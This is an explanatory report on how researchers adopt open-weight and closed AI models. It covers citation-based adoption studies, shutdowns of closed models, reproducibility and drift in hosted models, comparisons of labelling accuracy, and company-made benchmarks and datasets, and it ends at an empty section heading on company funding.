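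Most papers that cite a model only mention it. The team therefore collected 1.4 million citations with the sentences around them and had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, sort each into one of three classes:

- **Background.** The paper mentions the model but doesn't run it.
- **Use.** The researchers ran the model as it was.
- **Customisation.** They trained it further on their own data.

Each paper took the most demanding label given to any of its citations, so one misclassified citation could mislabel the whole paper. In a hand-checked sample, the classifier misclassified about 4.6 per cent of background mentions as use or customisation. If such errors are independent, a paper with ten background mentions has a 1 − 0.954¹⁰, or 38 per cent, chance of being wrongly counted as a user. The team estimated how often this happened to papers with different numbers of citations and subtracted the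 estimated errors. Without the correction, they would have overstated adoption, meaning use and customisation together, by 22 per cent and customisation alone by 124 per cent. Counting citations alone, as many earlier studies did, would have overstated adoption by 160 per cent.

The share of all scientific papers that adopted a foundation model rose from 0.06 per cent in 2016 to about 1.5 per cent in 2024. In 2024 the share was 38 per cent in linguistics, 19 per cent in computer science, 4.3 per cent in engineering and 1 per cent in medicine.

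Since 2019, 78 per cent of the models that scientists adopted have been open-weight. Researchers customised open models in 40 per cent of adoptions and closed ones in 18 per cent. But between 2020 and 2023, use of closed models grew by 423 per cent a year, while use of open ones grew by 24 per cent. Closed models started from almost nothing, since OpenAI offered GPT-3 only from 2020, so their growth rate exaggerates how widely scientists used them by 2023.

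The study mainly covers English-language papers with freely available text, and it misses researchers who ran a model without citing it. Microsoft paid for part of the work, and OpenAI contributed computing credits. Both companies sell access to closed models, but the main finding that open models dominate hardly favours them.

### Old models and small ones

Image-recognition models account for 62 per cent of the adoptions that Trišović and colleagues counted, and language models for only a quarter. ResNet-152, which Microsoft researchers published in 2015, was the most common choice in medicine, physics and engineering. It has about 60 million parameters and runs on a laptop. AlphaFold 2 made up 41 per cent of adoptions in biology and 56 per cent in chemistry. Google's BERT was the most common choice in linguistics. Much of science therefore came to depend on a few companies' models well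 before the contest between Llama and Qwen, though scientists mostly use copies that nobody can withdraw.

Scientists also adopt models late. The average adopted model was 3.3 years old in linguistics and chemistry and 6 years old in physics.

The models that developers build have grown much faster than the models that scientists adopt. In 2015 the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average new model, because researchers favoured a few image models that were big for their time. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average adopted one. Nearly three-quarters of new models that year had at least 1 billion parameters, compared with just over a quarter of the models scientists adopted. Researchers across all of science had adopted models with at least 100 billion parameters fewer than 10,000 times.

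Trišović and colleagues think science is losing out by using smaller models. Papers that used a model ten times larger collected 1.2 times as many citations and appeared in journals with a somewhat higher impact factor, even after allowing for field and year. This is weak evidence that larger models cause the success, because a laboratory that can afford them probably also has more staff, better data and better-known scientists. Scientists' use of smaller models also partly reflects what their work requires, since many tasks, such as counting cells in microscope images, may gain nothing from a very large model. Using smaller models is more worrying in fields that analyse text, where newer and larger language models can do things the old ones can't.

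### What language researchers run

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers from 2018 to June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on how computers process human language. The study used Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to read each paper in full and list every model the researchers ran. In a manual check of 100 papers, 94.6 per cent of the listed models were correct. When a Qwen model repeated the task, its lists matched Gemma's in 96.7 per cent of cases.

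Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6 per cent used at least one open-weight language model, and 47.8 per cent used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI's models appear in 95 per cent of the closed-model papers. As a result, much of what the field has learned about closed language models is about OpenAI's models.

These averages cover a period of fast change. The table below shows the shares at the field's three main conferences, with BERT and related models in a separate column.

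| Year | Closed models (% of papers) | Open-weight language models (%) | BERT-type models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33 | 23 | 82 |
| 2024 | 62 | 67 | 59 |
| 2025 | 65 | 82 | 44 |
| 2026, to June | 65 | 88 | 31 |

In 2023, when Meta had only just begun to release Llama, more papers used closed models than open-weight ones. Open-weight models overtook them in 2024 and their use has kept growing, while use of closed models has levelled off. The two shares for 2026 add up to 153 per cent, so at least 53 per cent of that year's papers used both. Researchers with a new method often want to show that it works both on a model anyone can inspect and on one of the strongest available.

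Meta's models appear in 15,126 papers, more than any other open-weight developer's, against 8,788 for Qwen, 5,359 for Mistral, 4,372 for Google and 3,815 for DeepSeek. These totals cover the whole period, so Meta's Llama benefits from its early start, and they don't show which family researchers choose today.

### Closed models with an end date

Dong and colleagues matched the papers with the deprecation and shutdown dates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish, and worked out each model version's status on 24 June 2026.

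| Papers that used a closed model from the three companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,575 | 100% |
| At least one version deprecated, whether or not it still ran | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one version shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| Every closed model in the paper shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

The 71.6 per cent figure is high partly because one retired version is enough for a paper to be counted, even if the researchers tested ten others. The last row, the strictest measure, counts the 1,348 papers in which none of the closed-model experiments can be rerun through an official service. These figures don't show whether the findings would hold up on another model, which replication attempts have to settle.

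Dating the models was difficult because only 14 per cent of mentions name an exact version. Where a paper said only "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the dates for the whole family, because companies usually retire a line together. But OpenAI had scheduled the first version of GPT-4o for shutdown while two later versions had no end date, so some papers may look more affected than they are. However, the team also left out of the affected groups the 13 per cent of closed-model papers that named nothing it could date. Dong and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, which is probably right for shutdowns but less certain for deprecations.

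The number of affected papers nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. One likely cause is that on 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down several widely used versions on 23 October, including one each of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. If it kept to that date, the share of papers with a switched-off model must now be well above a third, since GPT-4 alone appears in more than 6,500 papers. The first version of GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to close on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months, which is little longer than many papers take to go from first experiment to publication.

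### Software engineering

*Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Kyrkos and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,918 papers from the research and industry-practice tracks of ICSE, the leading software engineering conference, between 2019 and 2026. In 488 of them, researchers studied or applied language models, and 456 of those papers date from 2023 or later.

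In the research track, 21 per cent of the language-model papers since 2023 relied only on commercial models, and the rest used at least one open model. In the practice track, where companies describe their own work, 77 per cent used commercial models and 41 per cent used nothing else. Academics may therefore be testing methods on models that industry doesn't use, and Williams and colleagues point out that results on one model don't necessarily carry over to another.

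Model choice also varies by country. Of the papers whose contributors all worked in the United States, 35 per cent used only commercial models, compared with 10 per cent of papers written entirely in China. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially offer their models in China, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Why the counts disagree

Trišović and colleagues report 78 per cent for open models, Dong and colleagues 54 per cent and Williams and colleagues almost 80 per cent, but these figures measure different things.

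The 78 per cent is a share of adoptions. A paper that runs four open models and one closed model adds four adoptions to the open count and one to the closed count, so the closed model looks marginal. Dong and colleagues would count the same paper once for open models and once for closed ones. They also divided by all papers in the archive, while Williams and colleagues divided only by papers that use language models.

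The studies also differ in which models they include and how they classify them. Trišović and Williams both count BERT as open, but Dong and colleagues put it in a separate group. The broad study includes image recognition, for which almost every popular model has downloadable weights. In most of science, the typical open model is still a small image model from the 2010s, and the dependence on closed models that worries language researchers is still rare in those fields.

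Trišović and colleagues found that the use of closed models grew far faster than that of open ones, while the conference papers show open models pulling ahead. Timing explains the difference. The data from Trišović and colleagues end in 2023, before most Llama and Qwen releases could have reached published work. Scientists who wanted a strong language model at that time had little choice but to pay for a closed one. When companies published strong weights, language researchers adopted them within about a year and mostly kept using closed models too.

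Qwen has twice Llama's downloads, but Llama appears in far more papers, partly because papers published in 2025 often report experiments from 2024, when Llama was the usual choice. Downloads also come from companies, hobbyists and automated systems that don't publish research. Researchers may already have switched to Qwen despite Llama's lead in papers. If so, the change will appear in papers over the next few years.

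### Who gained access, and who lacks the computers

Free weights are useful only to people who can run them. At one byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, which fits on the graphics card of a good desktop computer. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 70 gigabytes, which requires a specialised card or several ordinary ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 2.8 terabytes, needs a cluster that few universities own.

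The most common model sizes in the ACL Anthology are 7 billion parameters, which appears in 12,198 papers, and 8 billion, in 8,826. The most popular large size, 70 billion, appears in 4,605. For their audit, Dong and colleagues needed about 90 hours of computing on single high-end graphics cards for all their work with a 31-billion-parameter model, including failed runs. With an open-weight model of that size, a research institute can process an entire field's literature without paying for an API. Someone without access to such a card would have to rent one or pay for a hosted service.

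Dong and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how widely each type of model has spread. The index is 0 when every institution has an equal share of use and approaches 1 when a single institution has it all. If one of ten institutions did everything, it would be 0.9. For closed models, the index fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026, and for open models of up to 10 billion parameters it ended at about the same level. For BERT-type models it has stayed near 0.81 since 2018, which suggests that publishing in the field is roughly this uneven anyway. For open models above 70 billion parameters, it was still 0.90.

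The gap is real but easy to overinterpret. When few papers use a type of model, most institutions have a share of zero, so the index is high regardless of why they don't use it. The index doesn't distinguish a group that can't afford to run a 400-billion-parameter model from one that could run it but doesn't need to. Some researchers also use large open-weight models through a paid host, and the audit can't separate them from those who run the weights themselves.

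The differences between countries are large. The table gives the share of each country's papers since 2023 that used each type of model.

| Country or region | Closed models (%) | Open-weight language models (%) | BERT-type models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 61 | 74 | 45 |
| China | 56 | 68 | 51 |
| United States | 56 | 57 | 56 |
| Germany | 34 | 43 | 63 |
| India | 32 | 39 | 68 |
| Bangladesh | 24 | 31 | 80 |
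| Brazil | 29 | 23 | 51 |

In 2025, countries where the share of papers using open-weight models was ten percentage points higher had, on average, 32 per cent higher income per person. The link for closed models was weaker and statistically uncertain that year. Dong and colleagues see this as consistent with cost, because an API needs no local computers. A free model can be harder to use than one that charges by the request if the user has little equipment and a small job. The pattern is a correlation across 59 countries, and richer countries also have more researchers at the main conferences, where newer models are the norm. Still, it contradicts the hope that free weights would help poorer countries most.

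Small jobs on a closed model are cheap. Dong and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a study that sends 45,000 short texts to GPT-4o for classification at a cost of about 11 dollars, far less than the price of a graphics card. Running open models on a group's own hardware becomes cheaper for long documents, repeated runs and experiments on many models. In a 2025 questionnaire that Williams and colleagues cite, more than half of 57 researchers with language-model papers at ICSE were unsure whether they could keep paying for experiments on commercial models.

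In 2026, 29 per cent of the language-model papers from institutions new to ICSE relied only on commercial models, against 18 per cent of papers from established ones. More than a third of the newcomers were companies, which use commercial models more anyway, so the difference is not only due to limited resources. But it fits the view that a group's first project tends to use an API, because a group can get an API key in minutes and may wait months for a computing cluster.

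Research on language models in software engineering also comes from fewer places than other work in the field. Institutions from 53 countries published at ICSE between 2023 and 2026, but only 38 countries took part in research on language models. Chinese or American institutions appear on 74 per cent of the language-model papers. In the United States, 165 institutions published at the conference and 85 of them worked on language models. Seven of those 85 appear on more than half of the American papers on the subject. Williams and colleagues had no data on budgets or hardware, so they can't say how much of this concentration comes from a lack of computers and how much from expertise, interest or ties to industry.

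## What researchers can do with downloaded weights, and whether results can be repeated

Most recent papers on language processing use open-weight models, but many would have worked as well with closed models. Researchers need the weights when they want to change a model or look inside it. Weights also help anyone who wants to repeat an experiment years later.

### Eight uses of a model

CSET's list of eight uses comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named each family in the title or abstract. They removed any of these roughly 550 papers that only mentioned or prompted a model, which left 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed the weights. For comparison, they read 137 papers that used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

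| Use | Needs weights? | Share of the 258 papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining (adding general knowledge from a large body of text) | Yes | 8% | Researchers trained Llama 2 further on medical articles and guidelines |
| Compression (making a model smaller or cheaper to run) | Yes | 27% | Nvidia cut a Mistral model from 12 to 8 billion parameters |
| Combination (joining models or parts of them) | Yes | 8% | A Cairo University team joined an image model to a language model to write reports on chest X-rays |
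| Hardware testing | Yes | 1% | One team ran a compressed version of Llama 3 on a laptop and a phone |
| Modification (other changes to how a model works) | Yes | 16% | University researchers changed how GPT-2 handles long texts, so that it needed less memory |
| Fine-tuning | Mostly | 67% | An Ohio State team trained open models on chemistry, and one beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks |
| Examination (studying a model's internals) | Mostly | 27% | One team used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time |
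| Prompting | No | Left out | One team tested 15 models with 1,129 questions about images |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many papers used a model in several ways. The sample favours well-cited computer science. A sociology paper that used Llama to sort interviews and named it only in the methods section would not appear.

All 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3 relied on prompting, and none fine-tuned either model. Miller and colleagues had to search separately to find eight papers that fine-tuned a GPT-3 model through OpenAI's API.

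By June 2025 OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, half of what it had allowed earlier in the CSET project. Customers could choose among three training methods and see a few summary figures during training. This was enough for one team, which needed only 3,600 examples to show that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Another team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to plan the movements of a self-driving car, but couldn't measure how long the model itself took to answer, so the team didn't know whether it was fast enough to use on the road.

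Weights also let a researcher see the probability of every possible next word. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater to use instead. Neither "leaves" nor "water" is a likely next word for what she fills it with, but only leaves would work. A researcher can test the model's knowledge of the physical world by checking which word has the higher probability. Closed models usually return only the generated text, or at most the probabilities of a few of the most likely words.

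### Why one model gives different answers

The same model can give different answers to the same question. A model calculates a score, z, for each possible next token, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If the only candidates are "yes", which scores 1, and "no", which scores 0, the model answers "yes" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and almost 100 per cent at 0.1.

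A low temperature doesn't remove all the variation, because the scores shift slightly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that a server handles many people's requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose that researchers run a task many times and report the whole spread of results. A replication succeeds if it produces the same spread, even if no two answers match exactly.

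### An attempt to repeat software engineering studies

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, applied a similar standard to software engineering research. They collected 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences. OpenAI's models were used in 69 of them, and 18 of those 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The team got only five of the 18 to run, and had to repair the code for most of them.

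The researchers repeated parts of each study up to 30 times, spending at most 500 dollars per study. They counted a published figure as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95 per cent of their own results.

| Task in the original study | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between programming languages | 15 | No match: 79.9% success from Python as published, 46–55% when repeated |
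| Summarising code | 30 | None of the figures matched |
| Writing text-search patterns | 30 | 5 of 26 figures matched |
| Finding security flaws | 30 | About two-thirds matched |
| Sorting computer log messages | 30 | 25 of 32 matched |

Angermeir and colleagues could test only five of 85 studies, and concluded that two were partly reproducible and three were not reproducible. Dong and colleagues cite this result as none of 85 studies being fully reproducible, which is misleading because the other 80 were not tested.

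A result that varies more between runs is also easier to match, because its range is wider. In one setup of the security study, precision (the share of flagged programs that really had a flaw) ranged from 50 to 82 per cent over the 30 runs. The published figure of 75 per cent fell inside that range, but so would many others.

OpenAI was not responsible for most of the failures. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 left out too much to recover. Eight didn't name the model. Among the 18 that looked runnable, missing files and software version problems affected six each, while faulty code and retired models affected five each. Of these four problems, only model retirement is specific to commercial models. Angermeir and colleagues chose not to ask the original researchers, whose help might have rescued some studies. They also had no comparison group of studies that used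 only open weights, so the results can't show how much better those would have done.

Conferences award badges to papers after reviewers check their code. About a year later, half of the papers with the badge for reusable code no longer met its requirements. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, also found that badges don't reliably show that the code will still run.

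### Drift in hosted models

Hosted models can change over time, which researchers often call drift. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Chen, Zaharia and Zou had found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning APIs they tested, according to Chauvin and colleagues. In 2023 the same three researchers compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Michaelov and colleagues report that performance on a prime-number recognition test varied by up to 60 per cent. By comparison, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one version disagreed with itself only 2.8 to 7.0 per cent of the time when asked again. But OpenAI had labelled the March and June models as different versions, so the comparison couldn't show whether a version changes while its name stays the same.

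In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an experiment on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save five. Himmelreich used the same dated version of GPT-4o as the original study, with the same prompt and settings. In the original study, 41.5 per cent of answers favoured pulling the lever. The figure was 30.3 per cent on 5 March 2026 and 14 per cent nine days later. The second March test used only 100 requests, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model. The wording of the question mattered even more than the date. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, 99 per cent of answers were yes.

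The original experiment also used another model, o1-mini, which Himmelreich couldn't test because OpenAI had retired it.

*Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) describes a similar change in simulated groups of AI agents. The agents' rate of giving to others rose from about 60 to 93 per cent within days, although the model name stayed the same. The main comparisons between conditions still came out the same way, so a finding that one condition raises or lowers a response may last longer than the exact percentage. But averages can hide drift. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a bias halved between June and August while a related one stayed the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also found marked changes in OpenAI's models within about two months, through the same API.

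Chauvin and colleagues looked for drift more systematically. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in each reply. They flagged a change when one day's average probabilities differed sharply from the previous day's. The method costs about 14 cents a year per model, but works only for services that reveal these probabilities.

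Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that hosting companies rent out. These models made up about four-fifths of the sample, but they also changed more often, roughly once per model per year, compared with about once every four years for the closed models. The researchers asked some of the companies to confirm the changes, and none gave details.

They found no change in the 19 OpenAI models, including the version of GPT-4o that Himmelreich tested a few months later. Both results can be right, because the monitoring ended before March 2026 and the letter "x" wouldn't trigger a safety filter for moral questions. OpenAI probably kept the weights fixed and changed another part of the system.

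Renting an open-weight model is a much less reliable way for researchers to get repeatable results than running their own copy. The host may compress the model or change the software that runs it, even though the name and published file stay the same.

### Open and closed models for labelling text

Social scientists often use language models to label texts, for example to mark which posts are hostile. They check the labels against a sample that people have coded by hand, often with a score called F1:

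F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, and R is recall, the share of hostile posts that the model finds. If 100 posts are hostile and the model flags 80, 60 of them correctly, P is 0.75, R is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67.

*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) compared nine models on 34 labelling tasks from political science. Hilbig ran five open-weight models on a single laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and used the other four models through paid APIs. The table shows four of the nine. The costs and running time are for all 16,425 texts.

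| Model | Where it ran | Average F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's API | 0.668 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's API | 0.660 | $71 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Laptop | 0.648 | No fee, about 16 hours |
| GPT-5.4-nano | OpenAI's API | 0.632 | $4 |

When Hilbig compared the best API model with the best laptop model on each of 34 tasks, the API models scored 0.015 higher on average, and the laptop models did at least as well on 9 tasks. On simple tasks the two were almost level, at 0.740 and 0.735. On complex tasks, with long instructions or many categories, the API models scored 0.605 and the laptop models 0.555. Putting ten texts into one prompt saved time on the laptop but sometimes failed badly, and on one task 72 per cent of one model's answers were unusable.

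Closed models had a clearer lead in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), which compared models' scores for 250 news segments with human scores. The closed models' scores accounted for 82 to 84 per cent of the variation in the human scores, compared with about 75 per cent for two open-weight models.

Small gaps like these may be weak evidence about quality, because people disagree too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with three doctoral students on tasks from 14 political science papers. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and the disagreements clustered on the same ambiguous texts.

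Hilbig labelled each text only once per model, so the comparison doesn't measure repeatability. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling measured it in 2024 by repeating labelling tasks over several months. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that most of the language models varied more from run to run than human coders did. The exception was a copy of Llama on the researchers' own machine, which varied less than the human coders. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that the human coders all came from one pool of crowd workers, while the models differed from each other, so the comparison may overstate how consistent people are.

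A stable model can still be wrong in the same way every time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera show that switching models can reverse a conclusion, making a factor that appeared to raise an outcome appear to lower it. Researchers can use a sample of expert labels to correct for such errors statistically, but the corrected estimates are less precise. Combining several open-weight models recovers much of the lost precision.

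### The case for closed models

Researchers still have good reasons to use closed models. The strongest models are closed, and their lead is much larger on long tasks, such as those in Amazon's tests, than on labelling. Using a closed model through an API requires no special hardware, and closed models also tend to need less setup. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), a simple prompt was enough for GPT-4o to return answers in the required format for 96 to 97 per cent of texts. Llama-3.1-8B often failed to do so until the researchers added examples, after which it did slightly better than GPT-4o.

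Michaelov and colleagues reply that an easy experiment is of little use if nobody can draw a reliable conclusion from it. A closed model is a product with several parts, often including hidden instructions and filters, so outsiders can't tell whether a high score came from the language model itself. They also point out that researchers can rent open-weight models cheaply. In the United States, the publicly funded National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers examine the internals of widely used open models for free.

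Michaelov and colleagues' argument about capability is strong for research on how language models work. It is weaker for a political scientist who only needs accurate labels and can check them against a hand-coded sample, whichever part of the product produced them. Chauvin and colleagues found unannounced changes that cast doubt on Michaelov and colleagues' view that renting an open-weight model solves the problem of changing versions.

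Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some purposes, such as showing that a task is possible at all or producing something others can check. A mathematical proof, for example, stays valid when the model is no longer available. Researchers who study how a product affects the public have to use the product itself.

For labelling, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) advises starting with small models that are as open as possible and testing them on the actual task. Hilbig suggests labelling 100 to 300 texts by hand, then trying two closed models and at least two open-weight models on them.

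### Rerunning a study and rebuilding a model

A researcher who keeps the weights, code and prompts can rerun a study for as long as some computer can run the files. Michaelov and colleagues advise recording the hardware and software versions too, since both can change the answers slightly. A researcher who used a closed model can publish its raw answers, as Dong and colleagues recommend, so that others can check the analysis after the company retires the model, though nobody will be able to ask it new questions.

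Rebuilding the model is much harder, because nobody can recover all of its training text from the finished weights. Without that text, another team can't retrain the model to check the developer's account of how it was made, or change part of the text to see what difference it makes. None of the eight model families in the CSET study came with its training data.

Suppose a team finds that a downloaded model rates one party's speeches as angrier than human readers do. Anyone with the same weights can rerun the test to check the result. To find out whether newspaper articles in the training text caused it, the team would have to retrain the model without those articles. Researchers can do this with open-source models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers published the data and training code. Ideally, they would train several copies from different random starting weights to separate the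 effect of the articles from chance.

Secret training data also makes ordinary test scores harder to trust. Hilbig's tasks came from public datasets and published research files, so some of the correct labels may have been in the models' training text. A model that had memorised them would get the same high score every time anyone repeated the test.

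## Company datasets, company funding and the direction of research

Researchers usually test new methods on public datasets, and companies made some of the most popular ones. If many academics work on a problem because a company published free data for it, the company has influenced what they study without paying for the work. Citation records show how often papers use such datasets and how much attention company-funded papers get. These records are weaker evidence of influence, because they don't show what the researchers would otherwise have studied.

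### How a benchmark sets the problem

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a way of scoring results. The dataset contains inputs and correct answers, so whoever builds it decides what the task is, and the score determines what counts as progress. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to government funders, who introduced it to machine learning after enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the 1980s. The funders wanted to know what their grants were achieving.

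Researchers from Microsoft and several universities published a well-known example, Microsoft COCO (Common Objects in Context), in 2014. It contains hundreds of thousands of everyday photographs, with outlines drawn by paid workers around objects in 80 categories. The categories include giraffes and toothbrushes but not trees, so finding trees doesn't improve a program's score.

The score matters as much as the categories. A program draws a box around each object it finds, and the scoring software compares that box with the correct one:

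overlap = area the two boxes share / area they cover together.

Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels square and the program's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. An older academic benchmark, PASCAL VOC, accepted any box with an overlap of at least 0.5. COCO averages the results over ten cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, and this box passes only four of them. Researchers who wanted a good COCO score therefore had to place boxes precisely. This precision is useful for a robot that has to grip a cup, but makes little difference to a program that counts sheep.

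A company that publishes a benchmark gets many teams working on a problem it chose, and the common score makes it easy to compare their methods. Netflix did this with its film ratings, and the prize cost it far less than employing the thousands of people who entered. A company can also hire the people who do well. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) lists regulators, journalists and businesses choosing a model among those who rely on benchmark scores, so a company gains commercially if the standard test rewards what its products are good at.

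Academics gain as well. Koch and colleagues point out that well-funded institutions pay to collect and label the data, which lets smaller groups take part. Benchmarks made by outsiders can also influence companies, which reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on one called ARC-AGI.

### Which datasets researchers used, 2015 to 2020

Koch and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a site run by Facebook's research laboratory that matched papers to the datasets they used. Volunteers added tasks and datasets, and software searched for more papers. In June 2021 the site listed 4,384 datasets and linked about 60,600 papers to them.

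The software counted a paper as using a dataset if the dataset's name appeared in it several times, so it also counted papers that only discussed the data. To reduce such errors, Koch and colleagues dropped every case in which the paper and the dataset had no task in common. A paper that used three datasets counted three times.

They calculated a Gini index for each task to measure how unevenly researchers spread their work over its datasets. If a task has four datasets, used by 10, 10, 10 and 70 papers, its index is 0.60 after a correction for small numbers. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the index rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was smaller in language research.

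Researchers also use popular datasets for tasks their makers had not planned for. In the median computer-vision task, about 72 per cent of dataset use involved data made for a different task, compared with 27 per cent in language research. Only 7.5 per cent of papers on image generation tested their methods on data made for that purpose.

Datasets from twelve institutions, including universities and companies, accounted for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses that Koch and colleagues could trace to an institution. The researchers credited each dataset to the last-named author's employer, so a joint project between a company and a university counted for only one of them.

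Face recognition research relied on especially few datasets. Four of the eight most used were funded only by companies, the American military or the Chinese government, and those four accounted for about a third of all uses. One was Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of photographs of celebrities and other people from the web. Microsoft withdrew it after a controversy over privacy, but researchers had already used it in a good deal of work.

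Koch and colleagues suspect that a few powerful institutions shape the field's agenda through their benchmarks, but say that testing this was beyond the scope of their study. Any such influence would mainly affect academics. In a sample of projects from the same site, *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) attributes about 80 per cent to academic teams, 15.5 per cent to mixed teams and 5 per cent to companies alone.

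### What has changed since 2020

Meta closed Papers With Code in 2025, so newer counts come from other sources and follow other rules.

*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list the datasets in 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Use of ImageNet, the university-made image collection that dominated the 2010s, peaked in 2022. Researchers kept using COCO, and now also use it to test models that handle both pictures and text. Three tests of language models, MMLU, MATH and GSM8K, became much more common from 2023. A team led by university researchers made MMLU and MATH, and OpenAI made GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

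Researchers also publish far more benchmarks than they used to. Xue and colleagues estimate that benchmark papers rose from 10 per cent of the total in 2022 to 18 per cent in 2025, although their data for 2025 are incomplete. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) reports a lower share of 9 per cent (6,181 of about 66,000 papers at six conferences since 2023). It counts only papers whose main contribution was a new benchmark or other means of evaluation.

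Researchers have more benchmarks to choose from, but influence is still uneven among the institutions that produce them. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, scored benchmarks by their citations and by how many programmers had bookmarked their code, then divided each score among the institutions involved. The institutions' scores had a Gini index of 0.89, and three countries produced 83 per cent of the benchmarks. Meanwhile, the number of organisations that build models had grown from a handful to more than 160.

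The 0.89 is a rough figure because Cebrian and colleagues used a language model to identify where each researcher had worked and didn't check its answers against a standard register. Its wrong guesses may favor famous universities, which would make influence look more concentrated than it is. Cebrian and colleagues also see some benefit in concentration, because models are easier to compare when everyone uses the same tests.

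A count based on Hugging Face's Daily Papers, a selection of new AI research, gives a different picture of who supplies researchers with models and datasets. *Who Powers Open-Source AI Research?* (Wolf and Ríos, 2026) linked the 6,524 papers featured in 2025 to 9,154 models and 3,206 datasets. Among the 20 largest providers, MTEB, a shared framework for testing embedding models, had 35.9 per cent of the dataset references. Common Pile, a project that collects openly usable text, and Nvidia were among those that followed. Microsoft did not appear at all, and Google came 20th for models.

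Wolf and Ríos conclude that academic AI research draws on a diverse set of suppliers. Their ranking seems inconsistent with the conference papers, in which Meta's models are the most common open-weight ones. OpenMed, a medical project, ranks first, and several other suppliers near the top mostly repackage other developers' models. Hugging Face's paper pages list models and datasets whose descriptions mention the paper. If Wolf and Ríos used those lists, they were partly counting how many models cite papers rather than how many papers use the models. An organisation that uploads hundreds of files with the same reference would then rank very high.

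Companies now also publish text for training language models, in much larger amounts than any benchmark contains. Nvidia's releases are the largest from the five companies compared earlier. Hugging Face published FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens of web text, in 2024. The makers of a training dataset decide what a model learns from, but they don't tell researchers which problem to solve, because the dataset comes without a test. To make a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 rate several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings and kept the pages that the classifier scored highly. Anyone who trains on FineWeb-Edu therefore relies partly on one company's model to select good text. Citation counts can't measure how much that affects later research.

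### Papers with company funding

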